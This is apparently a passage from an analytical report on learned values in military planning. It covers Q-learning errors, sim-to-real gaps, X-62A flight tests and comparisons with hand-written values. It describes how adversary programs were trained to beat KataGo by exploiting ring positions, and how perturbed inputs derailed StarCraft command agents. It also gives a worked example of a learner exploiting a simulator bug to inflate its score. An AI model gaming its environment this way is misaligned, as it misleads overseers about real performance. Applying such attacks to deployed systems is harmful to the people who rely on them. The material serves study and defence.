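Some critics would reject all of these methods because each still ends in a single number. They argue that no common scale can measure a soldier's life against a bridge, or a civilian's life against an hour saved. A second objection comes from the law of armed conflict, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. It also forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Under this rule of *proportionality*, a commander must judge each case, and the treaties give no ratio that a programmer could use instead.

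The usual answer is that commanders make such trade-offs anyway. A commander who chooses a faster plan with higher expected losses is trading lives for time, and writing the trade-off down lets other people examine it. Corbett published the rewards in *AGAMOTTO*, so others can criticize them. A planner can treat absolute legal prohibitions as constraints and discard any plan that breaks one before scoring the rest.

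This only partly answers the legal objection, since proportionality has no fixed limit to enforce. It doesn't fully answer the first objection either. A choice between two plans shows which one the commander preferred that day, but not that a consistent exchange rate lay behind the choice. Philosophers make this point with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a commander can't say whether a fast plan or a safe plan is better. If the two were exactly equal, making the fast plan one minute faster would make it the better plan. Often the commander still can't say which is better, and then no single score can represent the commander's view.

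A planner can respond by keeping the totals separate. For any fixed policy, a program can learn one value function for urgent patients and another for routine ones, using the same updates as before. Over 100 two-period missions, the two policies in the evacuation example would on average serve:

| Policy in the first period | Urgent calls served | Routine calls served |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to urgent calls only | 51 | 21 |
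| Fly to every call | 42 | 42 |

The commander can now decide whether nine more urgent patients are worth 21 fewer routine ones without assigning a value to each patient. The choice still implies whether a routine patient is worth more or less than about 4.29 when an urgent one is worth 10, because the policies break even at that value (90 ÷ 21). But the commander doesn't have to apply the same relative values to the next mission.

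Two policies are easy to compare, but a program that searches through millions of them has to rank them at every step, which requires a single number or some other ranking rule. One compromise is to train several policies with different weights, discard those that break a legal limit, and show the commander the separate totals for the rest. A person then still judges proportionality, provided that the simulator counts the relevant harm. The scenario in *AGAMOTTO* consists of two squads and lists no civilians, so its values could not account for civilian harm under any choice of weights or limits.

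## Are the learned values accurate inside the simulator?

Trial and error can produce wrong values even if the reward matches the commander's intent and the simulator has no errors. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values, but only if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Real training stops after a fixed number of runs, usually replaces the table with a neural network, and spends most of its time on the actions that already look best.

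### Places the learner rarely goes

A program's early estimates determine which actions it tries most, and so where it collects its data. Suppose that after the first few runs of the evacuation example, the program favours flying to routine calls with two periods left. It still chooses at random in one step out of ten, and half of those random choices are to hold the helicopter. A routine call comes in the first period of 30 per cent of runs, so the program tries holding for such a call in only 1.5 per cent of runs. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for holding needs about eight tries to rise from 0 past the 2 for flying, even if the program already has accurate values for the last period. Those eight tries take more than 500 runs, and until then the estimate for holding is too low because the program has rarely tried it.

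The program completes longer plans much less often. If a plan is rewarded only after six unusual choices in a row, and the program makes each with a probability of 5 per cent, it will complete the plan about once in 64 million runs.

The critic has most of its data on situations that the learned policy reaches, so its values may be less reliable for plans that a staff devises itself. The squad in *AGAMOTTO*, which settled early on a policy without any kills, would have gathered little evidence about how its attacks end. If a staff proposes such an attack, the critic still returns a value, but the value does not show how little data supports it.

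### Disasters that training misses

If a disaster happens on average once in 10,000 runs, the chance that it never occurs in 10,000 runs is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The program needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance that it occurs at least once.

Suppose the disaster is the loss of the helicopter and its crew in the last period, with a reward of −10,000. This possibility lowers the true value of a ready helicopter from 3.6 to 2.6, but the program will still estimate 3.6 if the disaster never occurs in training. If it occurs once, at a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the estimate by about 1,000, and the program then needs roughly 66 ordinary runs to get back within 1 point of 3.6. Over a very long training the estimate averages 2.6, but it is almost always either about 1 too high or far too low. Keeping the estimate's standard deviation down to 0.3 would require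 a learning rate of about 0.00002. At that rate, closing nine tenths of the gap to the true value would take some 130,000 runs, compared with about 230 without the disaster.

Designers can use *importance sampling* to estimate the effect of a rare disaster with fewer runs. They make the disaster a hundred times as common in the simulator and give each one a hundredth of its usual weight in the average. The average stays correct, and 10,000 runs include about a hundred disasters instead of about one. Designers can only do this for disasters they have thought of.

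An average of 2.6, even if correct, does not show the small chance of a catastrophe. A *distributional* critic also learns the spread of possible returns. For example, to find the level that only 5 per cent of returns fall below, the program raises its estimate by a small step whenever a return is higher and lowers it by a step 19 times as large whenever a return is lower. These steps balance on average when 5 per cent of returns fall below the estimate.

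The commander can then use a *risk-sensitive* value, such as the average of the worst half of outcomes. The commander in the earlier example preferred a certain 2 for flying a routine call to an average of 3.6 for holding. Leaving the disaster aside, the worst half of the outcomes from holding average only 0.4, so flying has the higher risk-sensitive value. The two choices are equal if the commander averages the worst 80 per cent instead. But risk-sensitive values come from the same runs as the plain average, so if the disaster was missing from those runs in training, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes won't include it either.

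### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose five actions are all worth 0 and the program's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Some errors are positive and some negative, but the highest of the five estimates averages 1.16. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state to update the value of the current state, so this excess carries over. Over ten such steps without discounting, it can add up to 11.6.

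The overestimate grows with the number of options, averaging 0.56 with two worthless actions and 1.54 with ten. Because it is not uniform, it can change the ranking of plans, so that a position with many poor choices outranks one with a few better ones.

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from different runs. When the program updates A, it uses A to pick the best next action and B to score it:

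Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q_A in state s′. If a* ranks highest only because of an error in Q_A, Q_B does not tend to overestimate it too, because the errors in Q_A and Q_B are independent. The five worthless actions therefore now score 0 on average.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values. If one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the errors are as before, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Double Q-learning averages 0.76, because A picks the worse action about a quarter of the time. In the double deep Q-networks that Wilson used for air combat, the second network is usually an older copy of the first, so their errors are related and only part of the overestimate disappears.

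Black's program, which picks the behaviour with the highest predicted score, has a similar problem. If its eight behaviours were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, average errors of 65 to 80 points would make the highest prediction 115 to 145 points too high on average. The real overestimate is probably smaller, because networks trained on similar games tend to have similar errors.

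### Runaway values and lucky seeds

A network can also make its own errors grow. Take one with a single weight w, which values one situation at w and a second at 2w. Every run passes from the first to the second and then ends, and no step earns a reward, so w should be 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, updating the first situation gives

w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8 per cent with each update, so an initial error of 1 becomes about 2,200 after 100 updates. Updates of the second situation would shrink the weight faster than it grows, but a program that rarely trains on the end of the mission makes too few of them to stop the growth.

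Deep Q-networks reduce the danger by calculating the target from a frozen copy of the network. Black and Darken refreshed the copy every 1,000 steps and trained on random samples from a store of up to a million past steps, so that the network kept training on old situations. In the example above, a frozen copy alone slows the growth to at most 80 per cent per refresh but doesn't stop it.

When wrong values change the policy, the program collects different data and may stop visiting the situations that would correct those values. The learning collapse that Zhang and colleagues described can start this way. Training settings also matter. In *AGAMOTTO*, lowering the learning rate alone cut the average reward by more than three quarters.

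Training also depends on a *random seed*, the number the program uses to generate its initial weights and random choices. Black and Darken trained five sets of learned managers, each with a different seed, and the sets' average scores ranged from 13 to 692. The published margin of about 3 points on each average reflects only random variation between individual games. If the five training runs are treated as a sample, the standard error of their mean is about 124, though part of the spread comes from the different practice scenarios. All five sets were still improving when training stopped.

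### A Go program that was 99 per cent sure

In self-play, a program learns the value of a position when playing against opponents like itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had trained mainly through self-play, for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Like AlphaZero, it combines a tree search with learned move proposals and a value function that estimates the probability of winning.

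*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see the weights. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096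 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

In these defeats, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary loses to amateurs, so general skill doesn't explain its wins. The likely explanation is that self-play rarely produced ring positions. A comment under *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimates that they made up far less than a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games, too few for the network to learn a general way of judging them.

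KataGo's developers responded by deliberately starting 0.08 per cent of training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from these rare positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

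*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests this defence on later networks and adds two others. One alternates attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaces KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently. The table gives the win rate of a ring attack trained against each version.

| Version attacked | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
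|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. However, Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack on that network, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. By mid-2024, none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained attack.

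KataGo's developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that there are combinatorially many different ring positions. People who have seen a few can recognise the rest, but the networks seem to learn them piecemeal.

These attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, which a real enemy might not be able to do. Without that access the adversary did much worse, winning 6.1 per cent of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. An enemy who has watched enough of a planner's decisions might also learn how to exploit it.

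### Several critics, several opponents

A staff could guard against confident errors with an *ensemble*, a group of critics trained separately. If five critics value a position between 3.5 and 3.7, the staff has more reason to trust the figure than if their values range from 0 to 9. However, the Go results suggest that critics trained by self-play may all agree on a wrong value because none of them has seen the relevant positions. Several Go programs trained separately by different teams had the same weakness, and so did the vision transformer.

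Training against a *league* of opponents addresses the cause more directly. Suppose a force guards either a northern or a southern road, and earns 1 if the enemy takes the guarded road and 0 otherwise. Guarding the north has a value of 1 against an enemy who always goes north, but its true value falls to 0 against an enemy who notices and goes south. A league keeps both kinds of enemy in training. Against opponents who adapt, the best policy is to guard each road half the time at random, which is worth 0.5 whatever the enemy does.

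Both teams of Go researchers recommend such methods, which need more computation than self-play, but neither tested a full league on KataGo. The closest evidence comes from the nine rounds of attack and defence, after which the final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might be enough, although finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also mention a method that finds strategies no opponent can exploit much. Other researchers have scaled it up to Stratego, a board game that is closer to military planning than Go is because the opponent's pieces are hidden.

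### Larger boards, weaker agents

Most combat agents get far less training than KataGo, and their results worsen as scenarios grow. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Atlatl on boards from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 hexagons. Each agent trained for 10 million steps against a scripted opponent. One type of agent saw the whole board, while the other saw its surroundings in detail and the rest in compressed form. The table gives average scores over 100,000 games with random starting positions.

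| Board | Random moves | Learned, whole board | Learned, local view | Scripted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | −339.5 | 31.5 | 181.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 × 5 | −628.8 | −488.6 | 225.3 | 124.3 |
| 6 × 6 | −724.2 | −653.8 | 88.4 | 124.5 |
| 8 × 8 | −948.0 | −885.5 | −394.6 | 130.6 |
| 12 × 12 | −1364.6 | −1307.1 | −908.6 | 128.7 |

Random play also scores lower on larger boards, because they have more units to lose and longer games. On the 6 by 6 board, the local-view agent's score is 96 per cent of the way from random play's score to the script's. On the largest board, it is 31 per cent of the way, and the whole-board agent's is 4 per cent.

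Part of the decline comes from fixing training at ten million steps, which cover fewer games on larger boards. If each step is one unit's decision and no unit is lost, a game takes about 15 steps on the smallest board and 216 on the largest, so training covers about 670,000 games on the smallest board and 46,000 on the largest. Black and Darken expect that more training would let the learned agents keep outperforming the script on larger boards.

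The variety of scenarios matters as well as their size. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) trained a whole-board agent on one fixed 10 by 10 scenario. After only 2 million steps, it averaged 1,096 points, against 814 for the script. Having just two to four units per side also made the scenario easier, but the result is consistent with an agent that does well on scenarios it has practised often.

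All these scores measure how well the agents fight, but a value network could accurately predict the scores of an agent that fights badly. On the largest board, the network might correctly predict a score near −1,300 for the agent's side. A staff that used the network to compare two starting positions would then learn which is better for a force that fights almost at random.

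## Do values learned in a simulator hold in the field?

Suppose a program has learned the evacuation example perfectly, in a simulator where urgent calls come with probability 0.3. It tells the dispatcher to hold the helicopter for a routine call in the first period, and it values the two-period mission at 5.52. In the real operation, urgent calls come with probability 0.1. A ready helicopter in the last period is then worth only 1.6, and the learned plan earns

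0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.44

A dispatcher who ignores the program and flies to every call earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a learned system's results in its simulator and in the world. Here the gap is 5.52 − 2.44 = 3.08, but bad advice accounts for only 0.12 of it. Even the best possible plan would fall 2.96 short of the simulator result, because fewer urgent calls come in in the field than in the simulator. A staff therefore loses little by using the system to decide when to fly, but could be badly wrong if it uses the figure of 5.52 to decide how many helicopters the operation needs.

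The recommended decision can still be correct despite a fairly large error in the estimated probability of urgent calls. If that probability is p, a ready helicopter in the last period is worth 10p + 0.6. A routine flight is worth 2, so holding the helicopter is better when p is above 0.14. If the real probability is 0.2, the mission is worth 4.08 instead of 5.52, but the dispatcher should still hold.

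### Errors that training finds

A learning program tries millions of variations and keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to rely on mistakes in the simulator that favour it, whereas a fixed plan benefits from such mistakes only by accident.

Suppose the dispatcher can choose among twenty landing sites, and a programming error makes the helicopter ready again immediately after it uses one of them. If a plan flies to every call and picks sites at random, the simulator values it at 5.15, only slightly above its true value of 5.04. The learning program finds the faulty site and uses it for every flight. Because flights no longer seem to make the helicopter unavailable, the program also accepts every routine call, and the simulator values this plan at 7.2. In the field the plan earns 5.04, less than the 5.52 the program could have earned without the error.

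Someone watching a replay might notice that every helicopter lands in the same place, but not that the simulator's fuel consumption is 5 per cent too low, because the learned plan would look normal.

When a staff simulates ten equally good plans and picks the highest-scoring one, its score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several value estimates does. Running each plan a million times doesn't fix this, because repetition averages out chance within the runs but not the simulator's errors. Double Q-learning doesn't fix it either, because both of its sets of estimates come from the same simulator.

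### What simulators leave out

Air-combat research shows how much a simulator can omit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies, 11 of which don't use radar. Some of the others let agents see every opponent perfectly and use radar only for lock-on and missile guidance. Many studies also assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team. An agent that always knows everyone's position learns values that are too high for any plan that depends on finding the enemy first.

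Better sensor models are hard to build in open research because governments usually classify the performance of military radar. Outsiders can't easily check the existing models either, since only six of the 22 studies published their code.

Behaviour missing from a simulator can matter as much as inaccurate physics. In *AGAMOTTO*, the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery. They move in preset formations, and the prototype doesn't use the simulator's weather effects. More training can't teach the program the value of taking cover in buildings if its soldiers can never do so.

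The program's inputs are also limited to the squad's own coordinates and the expected coordinates of its objective, so a critic has to give the same value to a squad of ten and to its last three survivors in the same spot. If the enemy isn't where the leader's order places it, the value is for an attack on an empty position. Corbett calls the simulator's output shallow but not necessarily useless, because it can still help a leader estimate how long a movement will take and at what range a fight may start.

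### An enemy who responds

An enemy commander's decisions can't be measured in advance the way an aircraft's turning performance can, so simulators use a script or an opponent trained through self-play. Either can give a program good practice, but the results are not evidence of what a real enemy will do. Testing the program in a second simulator with the same script only repeats the same assumptions.

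A real enemy may also wait for the helicopter to leave before attacking. Suppose the probability of an urgent call is 0.1 while the helicopter is ready and 0.5 while it is away, and a routine call comes in with two periods left. Flying earns 2 and holding earns 1.6, so flying appears to be the better choice, even though it leaves an urgent patient without a helicopter half the time and holding discourages attacks.

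The reward counts rescues, so it gives no points for attacks that a ready helicopter prevents. With a fixed rate, the number of calls didn't depend on the dispatcher, so rewarding rescues led to the same plan as penalizing missed patients. Now the two rewards lead to different plans. If the dispatcher loses 10 points for each missed urgent patient and 2 for each missed routine one, flying loses 5.6 points on average and holding loses 2.

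An enemy who adapts is also harder to correct for than a wrong rate. A staff can measure a fixed rate, retrain the program, and trust the new values for a while. But if the enemy reacts to the retrained program, the measurements are out of date as soon as the staff acts on them.

### Disturbed inputs

A value is useful only if the description of the situation is right. Ordinary mistakes may do little harm. If the dispatcher mistakes one routine call in five for an urgent one, the value of the original two-period mission falls from 5.52 to about 5.42. But if an enemy places a false urgent call whenever the first period is quiet, the value falls to 4.08, because each false call wastes a helicopter worth 3.6.

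*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, examined this question using agents trained to command units in a modified version of StarCraft II. The agents trained on clean inputs in two scenarios, an attack across a dry riverbed and a defence, against an enemy that followed a fixed script. The researchers then disturbed the agents' inputs. In most cases, even small disturbances steeply cut the median reward over 100 games. Units moved back and forth around one position or went to parts of the map with no enemy.

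One agent was much less affected, but it had learned its task poorly. Another agent was also less sensitive after partial training than after full training. A staff therefore can't take steady behaviour under disturbance as a sign of a good policy.

The test assumed an attacker with full access to the agent's network, and disturbances chosen to mislead a network usually do more harm than random noise of the same size. It also measured rewards, not the critic's accuracy, so it doesn't show how far off the estimated values were.

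Later work has taken up only part of the problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, a US programme to study several aircraft acting on incomplete information while conditions change. Pierron and Lahire still list degraded communication among the conditions that air-combat researchers need to test. Dabholkar and colleagues proposed training agents on disturbed inputs, but the attempts to defend KataGo suggest that this may not stop new attacks.

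### Simulator-trained agents in a real fighter

The best evidence that simulator training can carry over to the field comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. Its agents first fought in simulated F-16 fighters. In December 2022, four teams, including one from the company Shield AI, loaded their software into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt as a test aircraft. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, in millions of simulated dogfights.

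DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports several flights over a few days, with a safety pilot on board and with simulated opponents and weapons. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The teams had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The agency did not specify what these differences were.

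*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This total doesn't separate changes to the learned agents from changes to the software around them, so it can't show how much of the work went into correcting for differences between simulation and real flight. But it does show that the aircraft's success depended on repeated correction as well as the original training.

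In the last of these flights, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The Defense Department had not disclosed who won, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The flights are therefore evidence that learned software can fly such manoeuvres safely, but they don't show how well it fights.

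A later project, Have Remy, tested the transfer from simulator to aircraft. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to evade missiles, as Aspen Pflughoeft reports in Aerospace America. The agents started in simple simulators with randomly varied conditions, and the best moved on to more detailed simulators. At least five then flew the X-62A, in about six flights. Participants said the method had worked and the agents mostly behaved as expected, though they made a few manoeuvres that pilots didn't recognise.

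This judgement comes from people involved in the project and is not supported by published measurements. The missiles were still simulated, so the flights could not have been used to find any errors in the missile model.

In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot objected that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. The objection about sensors is now out of date. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a training jet, and reports that integration and ground tests took three months. The success rate can't be calculated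 without the number of attempted intercepts.

The tests have also spread to other aircraft. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents began to control modified F-16s in the Air Force's VENOM programme while pilots in the cockpit monitored them.

### Why flying is the easier case

The same physics governs every flight, and engineers can measure how an aircraft responds. A flight program also gets feedback many times a second. Suppose a real aircraft turns 10 per cent less sharply than the simulated one. The program detects that the aircraft is off course and turns it harder. If each correction removes half of the remaining error, five corrections leave about 3 per cent of it and may take less than a second in total.

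A dispatcher who holds the helicopter must wait a whole period to learn whether an urgent call comes. One quiet period is poor evidence that holding was wrong, and the dispatcher can't go back and try the other choice. In a campaign, the result of a decision may take weeks to appear, and by then the enemy and many other decisions have influenced it.

A program can also fly well with inaccurate values if they rank its actions correctly. But a planner deciding whether a mission is worth its expected losses needs the values themselves to be accurate. The X-62A flights are therefore much stronger evidence for learned control than for learned rankings of campaign plans.

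### Training for a range of conditions

If a staff can't find the true rate of urgent calls, it can train the program on many rates. This method, called *domain randomisation*, draws new random values for the uncertain parts of the simulator on each run, so the program can't depend on one setting. 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on Have Remy, told Aerospace America that the hope is that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training.

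Suppose each run draws the rate of urgent calls evenly from between 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows what the two plans earn.

| Real probability of an urgent call | Fly only to urgent calls in the first period | Fly to every call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| 0.3 | 5.52 | 5.04 |

The program will learn to hold the helicopter for urgent calls, because doing so is better by 0.18 on average. That advice is still wrong if the real rate of urgent calls is 0.1. A program that is also given the number of recent urgent calls could estimate the rate and adjust its advice. The designers have to choose the range to randomise over, and randomisation can't add features the simulator lacks, such as buildings that give cover.

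*Robust optimisation* chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the Bellman equation, the planner takes the lowest value over all the probabilities p that seem possible and then picks the best action:

V(s) = max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ·V(s′))

For rates between 0.1 and 0.3, both plans do worst at 0.1, so the robust choice is to fly to every call. This scores 0.12 more than holding if the rate is 0.1 and 0.48 less if it is 0.3. Oddly, because the reward counts rescues, the robust planner prepares for the case with the fewest urgent patients. A staff can avoid this by minimising *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best possible result at the same rate. Holding has a maximum regret of 0.12 and flying to every call has 0.48, so the dispatcher should hold.

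Either method works better with a narrower range, and narrowing it takes data. Suppose a staff observes 20 periods and counts two urgent calls. If the simulator's rate of 0.3 were right, a count of two or fewer would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the staff has good reason to doubt the simulator and its value of 5.52. But at a rate of 0.2, such a count would occur about 21 per cent of the time, and the dispatcher should still hold at that rate, so 20 periods are not enough to settle the decision.

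Exercises can provide some of the missing data. *AGAMOTTO* uses a digital copy of a real training village, so the Army could send a squad along the same routes and compare its times with the simulated ones. Exercise data would be less useful for calibrating the simulated enemy, because the soldiers who play the enemy don't face real danger and may not think like the force they represent.

### Speed against detail

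Adding detail to a simulator slows training, which matters most when a plan is due within hours. *AGAMOTTO* ran its simulator at 50 times normal speed, so the baseline's 3.8 hours of training covered about 190 hours of simulated combat. If adding cover and reconnaissance reduced the speed to ten times normal, the same training would take 19 hours, more than three times the six-hour limit.

Training can take much longer. In one study that Pierron and Lahire describe, the network that chose between tactics took up to a week to train on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards, and the networks that flew the aircraft took nearly a month. The flight simulation, which ran on the ordinary processors, limited the speed of training, so faster graphics cards would not have helped much.

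One compromise is to train agents in a fast simulator and test them in a detailed one. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained agents in their own flight simulator and then connected them to VR-Forces, a defence simulator that did not support training. They report an 80 per cent win rate in ten-against-ten battles, but no comparable figure for VR-Forces. The original simulator can also keep calculating the aircraft's movements and send only the results to VR-Forces. In that mode, the agents still use the physics they trained with, so flying well wouldn't show that they can cope with different physics.

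The same team is now developing a way to train inside VR-Forces, at about ten steps a second. At that speed, one copy of the simulator would take more than eleven days to run 10 million steps, the amount of training Black and Darken gave their small-board agents. Running several copies at once would shorten the time.

### Learning from real operations

Even if the simulator is wrong, the number of trials alone makes it impractical for the program to learn from real forces instead. If each of the 21 ACE flights had included ten engagements, there would have been 210 in about ten months. At that pace, the 17,587 games that Chance and colleagues used for training would take about 70 years.

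Trial and error also requires deliberate experiments. A dispatcher program that chooses at random one time in ten, and holds in half of those cases, will leave one urgent patient in twenty waiting. Over 230 missions, enough to correct most of an error at a learning rate of 0.01, these experiments would leave three or four urgent patients waiting in the first period. A real dispatcher can't restart after a bad choice as a simulator can, and the enemy can watch the experiments.

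A program can still start with values from a simulator and correct them after deployment without making any random choices. Suppose it starts by valuing a ready helicopter at 3.6, when the true value has fallen to 1.6. Its advice becomes right once the estimate falls below 2, which takes on average about 16 periods at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 160 at 0.01. But at the faster rate, even after the estimate has reached 1.6, a single urgent call raises it to 2.44 and makes the advice wrong again.

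Real experience still leaves out the plans that the commander rejected. An enemy can also exploit the updates. If urgent calls stop completely, the estimate falls below 2 after about eight periods at the faster rate, and the enemy can then attack while the helicopter is away on a routine flight.

Engineers on the X-62A update their agents between flights instead. An official in an Air Force Research Laboratory account says the team can revise agents using flight data and fly them again within hours. The Aviationist (2026) quotes a similar claim from Lockheed Martin that engineers on Have Remy put lessons from live flights back into the agents' software. People can inspect each change before the next flight, and safety limits on the aircraft contain many of the remaining mistakes. A planning staff could also update its values between operations, but it would have far fewer results to learn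 from. Each update would also replace values the staff had tested with untested ones.

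## Which performs better, learned or hand-designed values?

Learned values can be inaccurate and still lead to better decisions than the values they replace, so only a direct comparison can show which approach performs better. The result depends on the *baseline*, the method with which the learned one is compared. Suppose a program that has learned the two-period evacuation problem perfectly earns 5.52 per mission, 9.5 per cent more than the 5.04 earned by a dispatcher who flies to every call. An expert's three if-then rules also earn 5.52. A study that published only the comparison with the dispatcher would make learning look necessary, even though the rules perform equally well.

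### Chess, where the simulator is exact

Chess is the cleanest test because a program that follows the rules is playing the real game. For decades, people wrote the values by hand. In the beginner's version, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used about 8,000 features. By 2016, Stockfish was one of the strongest programs with hand-written values.

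In 2018, DeepMind published the results of 1,000 games between AlphaZero, which had learned from self-play alone, and the 2016 version of Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, for 57.5 per cent of the points. It had won 28 games and lost none in an earlier match of 100, but critics complained that the time limit and memory settings handicapped Stockfish. Even in the longer match, the programs differed in search method and hardware as well as in values. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million.

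Stockfish's own history isolates the values better, because in 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and ktheir existing search. They test changes by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions with equal time, and the version with the network was clearly stronger. At first they kept the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions, but they deleted it in 2023, and the first release without it came out in February 2024. However, the first networks had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead with its hand-written evaluation, so the learned values depended partly on the hand-designed ones.

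Learning had several advantages in chess that it lacks in military planning. Everyone agrees on what counts as a win, both players see the whole board, and self-play provides an opponent who follows the same rules. Chess is also quick to simulate, so AlphaZero could play about 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of processors. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that rated ten games and ten military command processes on features such as tempo and available data. The study concluded that real tasks differ greatly from most of the games, mainly because games have fixed rules that programs learn to exploit. Some successes in video games also depended on data that armed forces don't have. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, for example, learned partly from hundreds of thousands of recorded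 expert games.

Easy testing also helped the people who wrote chess values by hand, because they could check every number they changed. The hand-written values that learning beat had therefore been refined for years, which is more work than most military baselines have had.

### Fixed problems and changing ones

Scholl and colleagues tested route planning with RAND's own modelling software and found that optimisation usually produced better plans than learning. Learning adapted better when threats appeared without warning, and a trained program could update a flight plan in seconds rather than minutes. RAND therefore recommends using learned planners for immediate suggestions, even imperfect ones, to give operators time to prepare a better plan by their usual methods.

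Whether speed makes up for a worse plan depends on how fast the situation changes and how long the better plan takes to find. If a plan loses 2 points of value for each minute of delay, an optimiser that needs five minutes to find a plan worth 100 delivers only 90, so a network that immediately returns a plan worth 95 does better. If the optimiser needs only two minutes, it delivers 96 and does better than the network.

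Optimisation can also solve the problem again whenever something changes. *The Autonomous Attack Aviation Problem* (Goodwill, 2021), an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, uses this approach as the baseline for an uncrewed aircraft that chooses which targets to visit as new ones appear. The baseline treats the current list of targets as complete and plans the best route for those targets. It performed better than the learned ADP policy in six of eight cases, and its results varied less. ADP did better in the other two, which had less fuel and few new targets, and it computed faster in all eight.

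A changing situation therefore doesn't by itself favour learning, at least against an optimiser that keeps replanning. The replanner's weakness is that it plans as if no new targets will appear. In the evacuation example, it would send a helicopter to every routine call unless its objective included the 3.6 points for a ready helicopter. Goodwill's results suggest that ignoring future arrivals reduced the replanner's performance only slightly in most of his cases.

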